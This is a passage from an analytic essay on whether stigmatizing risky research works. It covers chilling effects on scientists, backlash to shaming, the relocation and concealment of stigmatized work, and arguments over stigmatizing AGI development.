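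Kempner (2008) surveyed these researchers three years later for *The Chilling Effect*. Of the 162 people targeted, 82 answered. Of those, 51 percent had since removed provocative words from their grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7 percent had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, and 17 percent had dropped a study or decided not to renew one. Four people had changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who left the country and one who left academic research. Ten percent felt proud to be on the list.

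About a quarter changed what they studied, while many more changed only how they described it. The survey had no comparison group, and people who had suffered most may have been more likely to answer. Fear of losing future grants also played a part, as all but eight respondents had applied to NIH again. But Kempner's survey did count these changes, and there appears to be no similar count for virologists.

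The evidence on virologists comes mostly from interviews. *The New York Times* spoke to nearly two dozen of them, some anonymously, who described a retreat from sensitive experiments across the profession. Anice Lowen, who studies influenza at Emory University, told Undark that changes in what funders and reviewers expect are "soft and unpredictable". These changes are hardest on students, who may find two or three years into a project that they can't publish it. Goodrum said that many colleagues no longer speak in public for fear of harassment, including messages "saying that you should be dead".

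These accounts agree, but reporters looking for a chilling effect talk mainly to people who feel it. The scientists they named had usually given up a project rather than a career. Sutton thought about leaving academic research in 2014 but stayed. The accounts also mix three pressures that are hard to separate, since the same person may face a hostile senator, a slow review and an uncertain grant. Virologists mention the slow review most often when they explain why they stopped.

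Surveys of American scientists in general have found more disruption since January 2025. In a nationally representative survey by SciOPS, a project at Arizona State University, 55 percent reported editing keywords and 47 percent had explored retiring. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, apparently about the same survey, adds that more than a third had abandoned plans for one or more research topics. But the government was cutting grants in many subjects at the time, so these figures don't show how virologists in particular were affected, or whether stigma played a part.

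### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognize it and that natural predators could not control it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They asked researchers not to make such an organism and funders not to pay for it.

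Some of the signatories had been working toward mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had held a federal grant for early work on it and gave up the project after studying the danger. Her change of mind was persuasive because she was giving up her own research, whereas Lipsitch was asking other people to give up theirs. Nobody had to defend a career or a past accident, and the group did not treat earlier work as disgraceful. The group opposed building a whole mirror organism but accepted continued work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

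The warning in the *Science* article reached official rules about 19 months later, when the July 2026 policy named the creation of mirror organisms as an example of the research it bans. The explicit ban on gain-of-function research came 15 years after the ferret studies.

The ease of this success is a reason for caution. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and few laboratories had any stake in making one, so almost everyone who now abstains would have abstained anyway. Like the delegates who renounced gas shells in 1899, the scientists gave up something that did not yet exist. The norm will be harder to maintain if mirror cells become easy to build and someone finds a profitable use for them.

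## Backlash: when condemnation hardens its target

Condemnation can make people hold to an activity more firmly than before, which political scientists call backlash. This is worse for campaigners than being ignored, because it leaves them further from their goal than if they had kept quiet. To identify a backlash, researchers must estimate what the target would have done without the criticism, which is hard to do outside an experiment. Most of their work concerns governments that abuse human rights, so it applies to companies and scientists only by analogy.

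### Why condemnation can backfire

One explanation is that condemnation wounds group identity. In *Backlash against human rights shaming*, Snyder (2019) starts from psychologists' distinction between guilt, which concerns a bad act, and shame, which concerns a flaw in the person. People who feel guilty can make amends, but those who feel ashamed may see no way to fix the problem and may hide or turn their anger on the accuser. People also draw part of their self-respect from their groups, so they can take criticism of a national custom as a personal insult and rally around the custom, especially if religious or political leaders are ready to organize them.

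Snyder's example is the campaign by British churches in the 1920s and 1930s to shame Kenyan parishioners out of female genital cutting. Jomo Kenyatta, who later led Kenya to independence, cited the campaign as a prime example of British cultural imperialism. In the Kabare region, where the clergy discussed the practice with local people, the rate of cutting fell to 35 percent by the end of the century. In Kigare, where the clergy used shaming and excommunication, it stayed around 60 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two regions may have differed in other ways. Snyder also reports that a mother's own income and her access to world media were the strongest predictors of whether she intended to spare her daughters.

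Leaders can also gain at home by defying foreign critics. Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), argues that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between the two countries. Criticism from an ally threatens a relationship the government values, and its citizens are more likely to think the criticism sincere. Criticism from a rival threatens little, and a leader who rejects it looks like a defender of the nation. But governments find it easier to criticize rivals than allies, so the most common kind of shaming may be the most likely to backfire.

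Terman writes in Public Seminar that in 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China suggested renaming the American embassy's address "Snowden Street", after the man who leaked American surveillance secrets. Kenyatta's son Uhuru benefited more directly from defiance. The International Criminal Court had charged him with crimes against humanity, and in 2013 he won Kenya's presidency while denouncing the court as imperialist.

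A third mechanism works inside stigmatized occupations. Ashforth and Kreiner argue in *How can you do it?* (1999) that people in "dirty work" so often think well of themselves because stigma draws them together into a strong shared culture, which changes what the work means to them. Undertakers, for instance, can describe their job as comforting the bereaved, or concentrate on the skill it takes. Workers also choose flattering comparisons with other trades and give less weight to what outsiders think. *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work* extends the theory from the most despised jobs to stigmatized work more broadly.

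According to this theory, contempt from outsiders can strengthen the loyalty that a campaign hopes to weaken. It explains how people live with stigma, but it doesn't establish that stigma increases a trade's output.

### Countries before and after condemnation

The best-known statistical study is Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008), which covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. It measures shaming through Amnesty International's publications, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. It compares the shaming each country received in one year with its conduct in the next, allowing for its earlier abuses, wealth, population, wars and form of government.

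Governments rarely reduced killing, torture and disappearances after publicity about these abuses, which sometimes increased. Political rights often improved, for example through elections or new laws, though that result was statistically significant in only some tests. Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons for the difference. A government can pass a law more easily than it can control every policeman and prison guard, and some rulers use violence to cancel out reforms they made under pressure, as when Robert Mugabe's supporters beat and tortured his opponents during Zimbabwe's 2008 election.

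The increase in violence was small. In Hafner-Burton's estimates, going from no Amnesty publicity to the most in the sample was associated with a rise of about a tenth of a point on a 0-to-8 scale the following year. Amnesty may also publish more about a country when its researchers see violence getting worse there, in which case the worsening violence would be causing the publicity. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this but advised particular caution about the results for violence. The study is good evidence that shaming alone seldom stops torture, but weak evidence that it causes more.

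Shaming works better when it supports people inside the country. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes a study of more than 400 actions that human rights organizations aimed at governments. According to Snyder, this line of research found that shaming worked best where civil society was already resisting the government.

### Experiments on public opinion

China is a useful test because its government controls much of what its citizens hear. In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) collected 1,337 foreign criticisms of China's human rights record from 1979 to 2011 and found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported 228 of them. The newspaper was more than twice as likely to report American criticism as criticism from other Western countries, and it carried about five times as much in the four weeks after a clash with the United States.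 It left out nearly all accusations about specific abuses. The editors evidently thought that some foreign criticism helped the party.

Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in 2016. Some read that an American spokeswoman had criticized the state of women's rights in China, some read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and the rest read nothing. The American criticism lowered dissatisfaction with women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign a petition for improvements by 7.7 points. The African Union's criticism did not change opinions. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride, and it disappeared when respondents read a further sentence in which the spokeswoman blamed the government rather than the Chinese people. This last result is less certain than the others because respondents were answering the question for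 the second time.

Condemnation can also backfire without wounding anyone's pride. In a model by Chaudoin and Lim, whether an accusation persuades people or backfires depends on what they already believe and how accurate they think the accuser is. Suppose someone thinks a government is equally likely to be guilty or innocent of some abuse, but expects a rival to accuse it 40 percent of the time if it is guilty and 60 percent if it is innocent. On hearing the accusation, that person should lower their estimate of the chance of guilt from 50 to 40 percent.

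A later experiment tested whether the effect of criticism depends on whether people would choose to read it. In June 2021 Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three news stories they would like to read. About a third chose the one on American condemnation of China's response to Covid-19, and they were less nationalist than the others. Everyone then received, at random, either that story or one about monster movies. Among people who had not chosen the criticism, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 points. It had almost no effect on those who had chosen it.

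Gruffydd-Jones concludes that earlier experiments may exaggerate backlash, since in ordinary life most foreign criticism reaches only people who look for it. A government that wants a backlash has to publicize the criticism itself. Campaigners can take little comfort from this, though, because the criticism did not persuade the people who wanted to read it either. The backlash was also only partial, since reluctant readers became no happier with the handling of the epidemic and 5 to 6 points more willing to support an independent inquiry into it.

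*Whose critique matters?* (2025) reports that criticism of Israel from Americans, Jewish or not, reduced Jewish Israelis' support for Palestinians' human rights, while the same criticism from an Israeli did not. UC Merced's *Study Examined How Jewish Israelis React to Human Rights Criticism* (2024) describes the survey, in which more than 2,000 people in fall 2021 read a statement that Israel was partly responsible for the poverty of the Palestinians and had to act. The researchers attributed the statement to an Israeli, a Jewish American or another American. Respondents thought the Jewish Americans better intentioned than other foreigners, but criticism from them still caused a backlash.

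Other experiments have found that shaming works. Gruffydd-Jones cites three, published between 2014 and 2022, in which people who learned of international criticism of their country became more likely to disapprove of their government's conduct and call for reform. Shaming can also affect onlookers. In *Champions and pariahs*, Americans who read about one country criticizing another thought worse of the target and better of the critic, and their support for the norm rose slightly.

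Defying condemnation can undo some of its effects. *Does defiance work?* (2026) reports that when Japan or China rejected criticism of its human rights record, Americans' support rose for Japan, a U.S. ally, but not for China. Americans also became less sympathetic to the people in those countries who were claiming their rights. A government can therefore gain from defiance even if it doesn't sway its own citizens.

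### Leaving a way back

In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the criminologist John Braithwaite gave an influential account of how to shame people without hardening them. In what he called reintegrative shaming, people condemn the act firmly but treat the offender with respect, and they finish with a gesture that accepts the offender back. In stigmatizing shaming, they treat the offense as the person's whole character. The offender then loses the chance of a respectable life and joins other outcasts who approve of such offenses.

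In the 1990s, researchers in Canberra tested a form of this idea by randomly sending offenders to court or to a conference where they faced their victims and people who cared about them. Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and Daniel Woods reported in 2000 that young violent offenders who went to conferences committed 38 fewer offenses a year per 100 people than those who went to court. Conferences made no difference to young thieves and slightly increased offending among drunk drivers. Conferences differ from trials in many ways, so the lower offending among young violent offenders can't be credited to the kind of shaming alone.

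Snyder applies Braithwaite's advice to campaigns, arguing that critics should condemn conduct the target can change, and that the criticism should come from insiders or from outsiders the target respects. Chinese nationalists, for example, helped end foot-binding by arguing that it made China look backward. Two of the more successful campaigns against technologies also avoided permanently condemning people for past involvement. A company that had supplied parts for landmines could clear its name with a written promise, and the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria did not treat earlier work on them as disgraceful.

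Leaders are a fairer target than staff because they make the decisions, and the Chinese experiment suggests that blaming them alone can avoid a wider backlash. But they are hard to shame. Snyder notes that politicians are used to criticism and that public relations advisers protect executives. Pressure is more likely to reach leaders through relatives, peers and customers. Keeping the blame on leaders is also difficult. Snyder found that ten recent Human Rights Watch reports all criticized senior policymakers, but that every abuse also reflected attitudes many ordinary people shared, so those people could feel accused too.

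Rank-and-file staff are easier to hurt, but a campaign may hurt the wrong ones. Snyder cites research by Galia Press-Barnathan, who argues that boycotts of Israeli events and products hurt cosmopolitan Israelis, while committed nationalists dismiss them. Condemning everyone at a company could likewise do the most harm to employees who already have doubts. Some might leave, but others might stop voicing their doubts to avoid siding with people who despise their colleagues.

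### Virologists and state legislatures respond

People under attack can also organize. In January 2023, as government advisers were preparing to recommend wider oversight of risky pathogen research, Goodrum and other virologists published a defense of the field. They complained that a small but vocal group had mixed up reasonable questions about laboratory safety with speculation about the origins of Covid-19. They emphasized the vaccines and drugs that virology had produced, explained why gain-of-function methods are common, and described the existing rules.

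Ashforth and Kreiner's theory would predict much of this, since the virologists were stressing the most admirable part of their work and questioning how well their critics understood it. But they conceded that some experiments were too dangerous, and there is no sign that virologists did more of the disputed work in response; many avoided it. Condemnation seems to have hardened what they said in public without making their research bolder. Their defense did not stop the government from suspending grants two years later.

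State legislatures penalized financial companies that shunned the energy industry. In 2021 Texas barred state funds from investing in financial companies that "boycott" the industry and barred public bodies from signing many contracts with them. A companion law used contract restrictions to protect the gun industry. The energy law followed earlier state laws against boycotts of Israel. West Virginia, Kentucky and Oklahoma passed similar energy laws in 2022. That August the Texas comptroller listed ten companies as boycotters, including BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, even though BlackRock still held large investments in oil companies.

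The laws cost Texans money. The economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated that after five large banks left the state's municipal bond market, local governments paid an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on the first $32 billion they borrowed. But the laws also put pressure on investors. A Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock in 2024. BlackRock left an alliance of climate-conscious investors in January 2025, and Texas removed it from the blacklist that June. The change of president in Washington and a lawsuit by Texas and other states also pushed BlackRock to leave the alliance, so the blacklist was only part of the cause.

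Divestment had probably done little to the oil companies' cost of capital, which suggests that the legislators were reacting to the insult as much as to any financial injury. Link and Phelan's point about power also applies. The campaigners had persuaded some investors to act on their disapproval, but the states controlled contracts and pension funds, and they used them to make it expensive to shun the industry.

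### When backlash is most likely

Backlash is more likely when the critic is a rival. In China, criticism backfired when it came from the United States but not from the African Union. But the Israeli experiment also found a backlash against Americans, whose country is Israel's closest ally. *Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming* found that Brazilians who were strongly attached to their nation were more likely to reject foreign criticism of its climate record, whoever made it.

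Condemnation hardens its target only if the target has an audience that rewards defiance. Texas politicians had one, because oil provides many of the state's jobs, and so did the Norwegian government when it resumed whaling. The Brazilian experiment suggests that audiences reward defiance only up to a point, since even nationalists gave little support to virulent attacks on foreign critics. When defiance is not rewarded, the target has more reason to deny or rename what it is doing. Syria's government denied using gas, and Philip Morris changed its parent company's name.

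Backlash is more likely when the target has no acceptable way out, but such targets usually also have the most to lose, so outside an experiment it is hard to tell wounded pride from self-interest. Motorola could renounce landmines and go on selling phones, while Alliant Techsystems, a major mine contractor, defended its record. A company in that position would probably have defended itself against polite criticism too. Backlash isn't needed to explain the American return to landmines in 2025 either, since the Pentagon gave military reasons.

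## Relocation and concealment: where stigmatized work goes

People whose work has become stigmatized can defend it, give it up, or carry on where fewer critics will notice. They can relocate the work to another country, funder or firm, or conceal it by continuing in secret or calling it something else. In either case, a campaign against the work can seem to succeed while much of it continues.

### How to detect each

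A move abroad is the easiest to detect, because output rises in one country as it falls in another. Researchers can count papers, sales or staff by country and compare them with a similar activity that nobody condemned, since the stigmatized activity might have been growing abroad anyway.

Secret work does not appear in such counts. It usually comes to light through a defector, an accident, a leak or an inspection, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence where none of these is likely. To detect work that has only been renamed, an investigator has to look at what people do. Kempner could find this out about the condemned sex researchers only by asking them, and many more of them had changed their wording than their subject.

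### When moving the work raises the risk

Suppose an activity carries 100 units of risk and stigma stops 40 percent of it, but half of the stopped work moves elsewhere, where it is 1.5 times as risky. The moved work adds back 30 units (20 × 1.5), so total risk falls by 10 percent, to 90. If the moved work is 2.5 times as risky, it adds back 50 units and total risk rises to 110.

If stigma stops a share *s* of an activity, a fraction *d* of the stopped work reappears elsewhere, and the moved work is *r* times as risky, then risk falls by *s*(1 − *d*×*r*). The campaign increases risk whenever *d*×*r* is greater than 1. If half of the stopped work moves, for example, risk increases once the moved work is more than twice as risky.

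The share of work that stigma stops affects the size of the change in risk but not its direction. With *d* at 0.5 and *r* at 2.5, a campaign that stopped 80 percent of the work would raise risk by 20 percent, twice as much as one that stopped 40 percent. Campaigners who expect dangerous work to move therefore can't offset the added risk by campaigning harder.

All three numbers are hard to measure. The share *s* should leave out people who would have stopped anyway, and *d* should leave out work that other countries would have done anyway. The relative risk *r* can be below 1 if the work moves somewhere safer. Secrecy probably raises *r*, because people hiding their work can't easily ask for safety advice or warn neighbors after an accident.

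### Stem cells after 2001

The best measurements of relocation come from research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money, so the policy expressed moral disapproval without banning the research.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tracked the later papers that cited 16 of the field's founding articles. They compared American and foreign authors, then made the same comparison for RNA interference, another 1998 breakthrough, which the policy did not affect. American stem-cell output was 35 to 40 percent lower than they would have expected. Relative to work abroad, it was about 59 percent lower in 2002–03 and 29 percent lower in 2004–07, and by 2007 the gap was no longer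 statistically significant. The gap would also widen if foreign scientists expanded their work while American output stayed the same.

Researchers at elite American universities recovered almost completely, and papers written with foreign partners were less affected than purely American ones. Furman and colleagues concluded that well-connected scientists found other money or worked with people in countries with looser rules. Others cut back, including Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because it required private money and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

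Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found 1,847 papers on these cells published up to 2010. American authors had a 34 percent share, the same as in RNA interference, so the researchers found no significant effect on the national total. But the work had moved within the country. Several states began funding it, providing a combined $250 million in 2007. California came to produce 30 percent of American papers, while output declined in states that offered no money. Furman and colleagues doubt that state money started the recovery, since little of it had arrived by 2004.

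Work also moved abroad or grew there. Almost 30 percent of the American papers had foreign co-authors, mostly from countries with permissive rules. Some scientists in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given them an opening. Ten countries with tight rules or strong cultural objections, including Germany and Japan, published only 11 percent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, but 28 percent of those on other stem cells. National restrictions can evidently reduce work within a country, especially when no private or regional money replaces what the government withholds.

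In the United States, only the creation of new cell lines, which the policy had targeted, clearly shrank. Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that it fell by about 6 percent relative to the rest of the field, while countries with permissive rules did more of it. For someone who objects to destroying embryos, an embryo destroyed in Israel counts the same as one destroyed in Wisconsin, so *r* is 1. Since *d* is probably also close to 1, the policy achieved little by that standard. It affected research through money rather than shame, because most scientists in the field disagreed with it and were not embarrassed by their work.

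### When scientists leave, the work may not follow

Losing funding can drive scientists out of a country even when nobody disapproves of their work. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories whose main NIH grants came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018. NIH renewed all the grants in the study, but over a fifth of them only after a gap of more than 30 days. The researchers used tax records to compare staff in the interrupted laboratories with staff in laboratories whose funding had continued.

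In laboratories that depended on a single grant of this kind, a gap raised the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent. That is 30 extra people for every 1,000 staff. About 15 of them seem to have left the country, and the rest probably stayed but had no job. Roughly 26 of the 30 published less than before. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were the most affected. Faculty jobs were not affected, nor were staff in laboratories with several grants.

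Counting departures would therefore overstate how much research moved, because most of these people seem to have taken little of it with them. Senior scientists are more likely to keep their work going, since they have reputations, contacts and other funders. A country could lose many young researchers to a campaign or funding rule while its leading laboratories carried on much as before. The study can't show how many would leave because of stigma, since the gaps were administrative delays that implied no judgment of the research.

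### Coronavirus experiments in Wuhan

When the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014, Shea warned that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions. American money supported coronavirus experiments in Wuhan during the pause, but NIH had awarded the grant to EcoHealth Alliance in May 2014, five months before the pause, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology was already one of its partners. The timing therefore doesn't fit the view of many critics that the pause moved the work to Wuhan.

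Emails that a campaign group obtained by suing NIH show how the experiments got past the pause. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that the Wuhan scientists built two hybrid viruses in September 2015 by putting genes from newly found bat viruses into a related one. EcoHealth told NIH about the hybrids the following spring and proposed to test whether they could infect human cells and mice carrying human genes. It also wanted to make hybrids related to MERS.

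More than a dozen NIH scientists considered the proposal by email. One judged the SARS-like viruses "technically not covered by the pause", because they were relatives of SARS rather than SARS itself. In July 2016 NIH allowed the work on condition that the researchers stop and report the result if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was built from. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that he was happy to hear "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted". Daszak and Anthony Fauci have since maintained that the experiments were never gain-of-function research under the government's definition.

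The Republican-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024), in *An Evaluation of the Evidence Surrounding EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.'s Research Activities*, concluded that the experiments were gain-of-function research and that Fauci had misled the public. One of the hybrid viruses later proved much more infectious than its parent in mice with human genes. That supports critics who thought the reviewers were too trusting, but the funding pause covered experiments that officials could reasonably expect to have such a result, so the dispute is partly about what they should have foreseen. These particular viruses were too genetically distant from the virus that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.

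*The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, examined the supervision of the research, not the science. It found that NIH took almost two years to follow up on the missing progress report that described the more infectious hybrid. After the pandemic began, the Wuhan institute stopped cooperating, and EcoHealth could not get the institute's scientific records. An American funder has little power over a foreign laboratory that refuses to answer, which is a good reason to expect *r* to be above 1 when this kind of research moves abroad.

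The Wuhan case is therefore better evidence of a gap in the rules than of relocation. An exemption based on how closely a virus resembled SARS let some of the work continue without anyone having to move or hide it. There appears to be no count of gain-of-function research by country, so it is unknown whether other such work has moved abroad. One American-funded scientist, whose proposal failed after more than two years of review, told Undark that "these rules aren't everywhere" and wondered who would do the work instead.

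### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos, and an international meeting of scientists had declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to proceed. He took unpaid leave from his university. A Chinese court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and it sentenced him to three years in prison.

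He Jiankui hid his gene-editing project from regulators, but several American scientists knew of it. Some advised against it, and none stopped it. He had prepared publicity videos and seems to have expected admiration, so he needed secrecy only until the children were born. A journalist found documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials and exposed the project a day before He Jiankui planned to announce it. Stigma and the Chinese guidelines both gave him reason to hide, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The guidelines carried weak penalties at the time, which suggests he may have feared being stopped more than being punished.

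Condemnation was nearly universal, and China made the practice a crime in 2021. A third child was born from the same project, but there has been no well-documented case since. Much of that restraint may reflect the technique's errors, which gave even supporters a reason to wait. Those errors are becoming less of an obstacle. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work on embryos with a newer technique that is often more precise.

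Companies have begun to challenge the norm openly. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that another American startup, Preventive, had looked at countries that might allow the procedure, including the United Arab Emirates. If a company goes abroad, it will be mainly because US law prevents regulators from even considering a trial. Some investors are willing to be associated with such companies, which suggests that the stigma has weakened, at least among them.

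### Cigarette marketing abroad and online

Tobacco companies advertise far more visibly in poor countries than in rich ones. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers led by Emily Savell counted tobacco advertisements in 462 communities in 16 countries. They estimated that communities in low-income countries had 81 times as many as those in high-income countries. The estimate is very imprecise, but even the low end of its range is about four times.

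This does not establish that shame drove the advertising abroad. Rich countries had passed more laws against it, and poorer ones had growing populations with more money to spend. In the 1980s the US government threatened trade sanctions to open Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand to American cigarettes. The economists Frank Chaloupka and Adit Laixuthai estimated that opening these markets had increased smoking per person there by almost 10 percent by 1991. Most of the trade pressure came before California's first television advertisements against the industry, so the companies were already expanding for profit. Only sales that they would not have pursued without the shame should count toward *d*.

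Online marketing is closer to concealment, because a paid endorsement can look like an ordinary person's photograph. In 2019 Philip Morris International suspended a social media campaign for its heated-tobacco device after Reuters asked about the young people promoting it. One was a 21-year-old woman in Russia, although the company's own standards ruled out models under 25. Advertising bans gave the company a legal reason to market this way, but it withdrew the campaign worldwide, even where it was probably lawful, so embarrassment also had some effect.

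Neither shift has cancelled out the decline in smoking. The World Health Organization estimates that the number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, while the world's population grew by about a third. Taxes and laws account for much of the decline. The companies have also moved some of their business to vapes and nicotine pouches, and for smokers who switch completely, *r* is probably well below 1.

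### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, joined it, and then secretly expanded its own program. From 1973 it did much of the work through Biopreparat, an organization that outwardly made civilian medicines and vaccines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

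The first strong sign of the secret Soviet biological weapons program came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records. Some American experts believed the official story for years. Firm evidence of the program came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

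Stigma did not create this program, which was already secret before 1972. Soviet leaders reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and wanted the weapons for military reasons. The treaty carried no realistic penalty, so the cover story probably served mainly to protect the country's standing and its relations with the West. The Soviet government publicly accepted the norm while breaking it, as Syria later did with chemical weapons. Secrecy also made the accident more dangerous, because officials would not tell local doctors what people had inhaled.

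Some stigmatized work ended outright. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, but President Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Much of that restraint may therefore be a selection effect, with states giving up weapons they think they don't need. Yeltsin ordered an end to the Soviet program in 1992. The US State Department has since concluded that Russia still has an offensive program, which Russia denies. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could check.

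## The case for and against stigmatizing advanced AI development

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has made one of the fullest cases for stigmatizing AI development as campaigners stigmatized poison gas and landmines. His target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Miller fears that AGI would lead to a superintelligence, far more capable than any human, that could kill everyone. In 2023 he predicted a moral backlash strong enough to delay AGI for a long time. In online discussions in 2025 he urged people to create that backlash by calling those who lead, staff, fund and defend the industry evil.

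### Miller's argument

Most forecasters in 2023 asked how hard AGI would be to build and assumed that money and talent would keep coming. Miller thought public anger could cut off both. He expected the anger to come more from lost jobs, sexual chatbots and AI-assisted killings than from abstract arguments about extinction. Tying AGI to things people already condemn would be grafting, as with landmines.

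Miller mainly hopes that shame would drive staff away. He argues that AI researchers are used to admiration, have little experience of contempt, and could easily move to computer games or cybersecurity. Investors might exclude AI companies as some exclude tobacco, and chip makers, cloud providers, lawyers and even landlords might refuse their business. He has less hope for a customer boycott. When a critic suggested one, Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people would not suddenly give up Gmail or Windows. The critic thought a boycott was easier to ask for, since far more people use those products than know anyone who builds AGI.

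Miller expects stigma to work faster than law, because legislation has to wait for elections and faces well-funded lobbying, while people can stop admiring someone's job immediately. They can also watch friends and colleagues and report those who continue the work. He still wants laws, but argues that police will enforce them against rich companies only if they already think the companies are doing wrong. He rejects violence, which he expects would discredit the movement.

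Parts of Miller's argument fit the record badly. Miller says that banning gas was fairly easy once people had seen it used in the First World War, but the first ban came before any army had gas shells. Motorola gave up selling parts for landmines because they brought in almost nothing, whereas AI chips are Nvidia's main business. Investors have not backed away either. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic, which was founded on the fear that AI could end humanity, as a $1 trillion public company that is losing its old allies in the safety movement.

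### What the public dislikes and what it condemns

The public anger that Miller predicted has partly arrived. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys based on random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Scripps News (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent hold this view.

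Most of these poll questions concern AI's effects. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 percent of respondents call AI bad for society, but 50 percent call it good for them personally. About two-thirds see a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs, and a third see a high risk of human extinction. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, found that two-thirds of adults thought significant harm to humanity likely if companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards. A company could answer that worry by adding safeguards, so the worry is closer to factual criticism than to stigma.

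Pollsters rarely ask whether building AI is wrong in itself. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) did, and 49.5 percent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. The rest agreed, took a middle position or did not answer, so only a minority condemned it outright. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans want strict regulation, which people usually want for something dangerous but legitimate.

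Some opponents do hold their view as a moral conviction. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most people did not oppose using AI, but that most of those who did would not change their minds if it proved beneficial. Their attitudes to four different uses, including art and romantic companions, also moved together, as if they came from one underlying judgment. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the study's analysis of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 found more moral language about AI than about vaccines or genetically modified crops. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 percent less. Michael Inzlicht, the psychologist in whose laboratory Oldemburgo de Mello did the work, stresses in his introduction to her *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that these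 people are a loud minority. The study also asked about using AI, and someone can refuse to use a chatbot without thinking its makers are immoral.

Protests against AI show the same mixture of motives. In September 2025 a man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others did so outside Google DeepMind's in London, to protest the race to build more powerful systems. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), which examines anti-AI feeling as a moral panic, cites an *Atlantic* article on why college students were booing graduation speeches about AI. Graduates entering a difficult job market may be objecting to AI's effect on their prospects.

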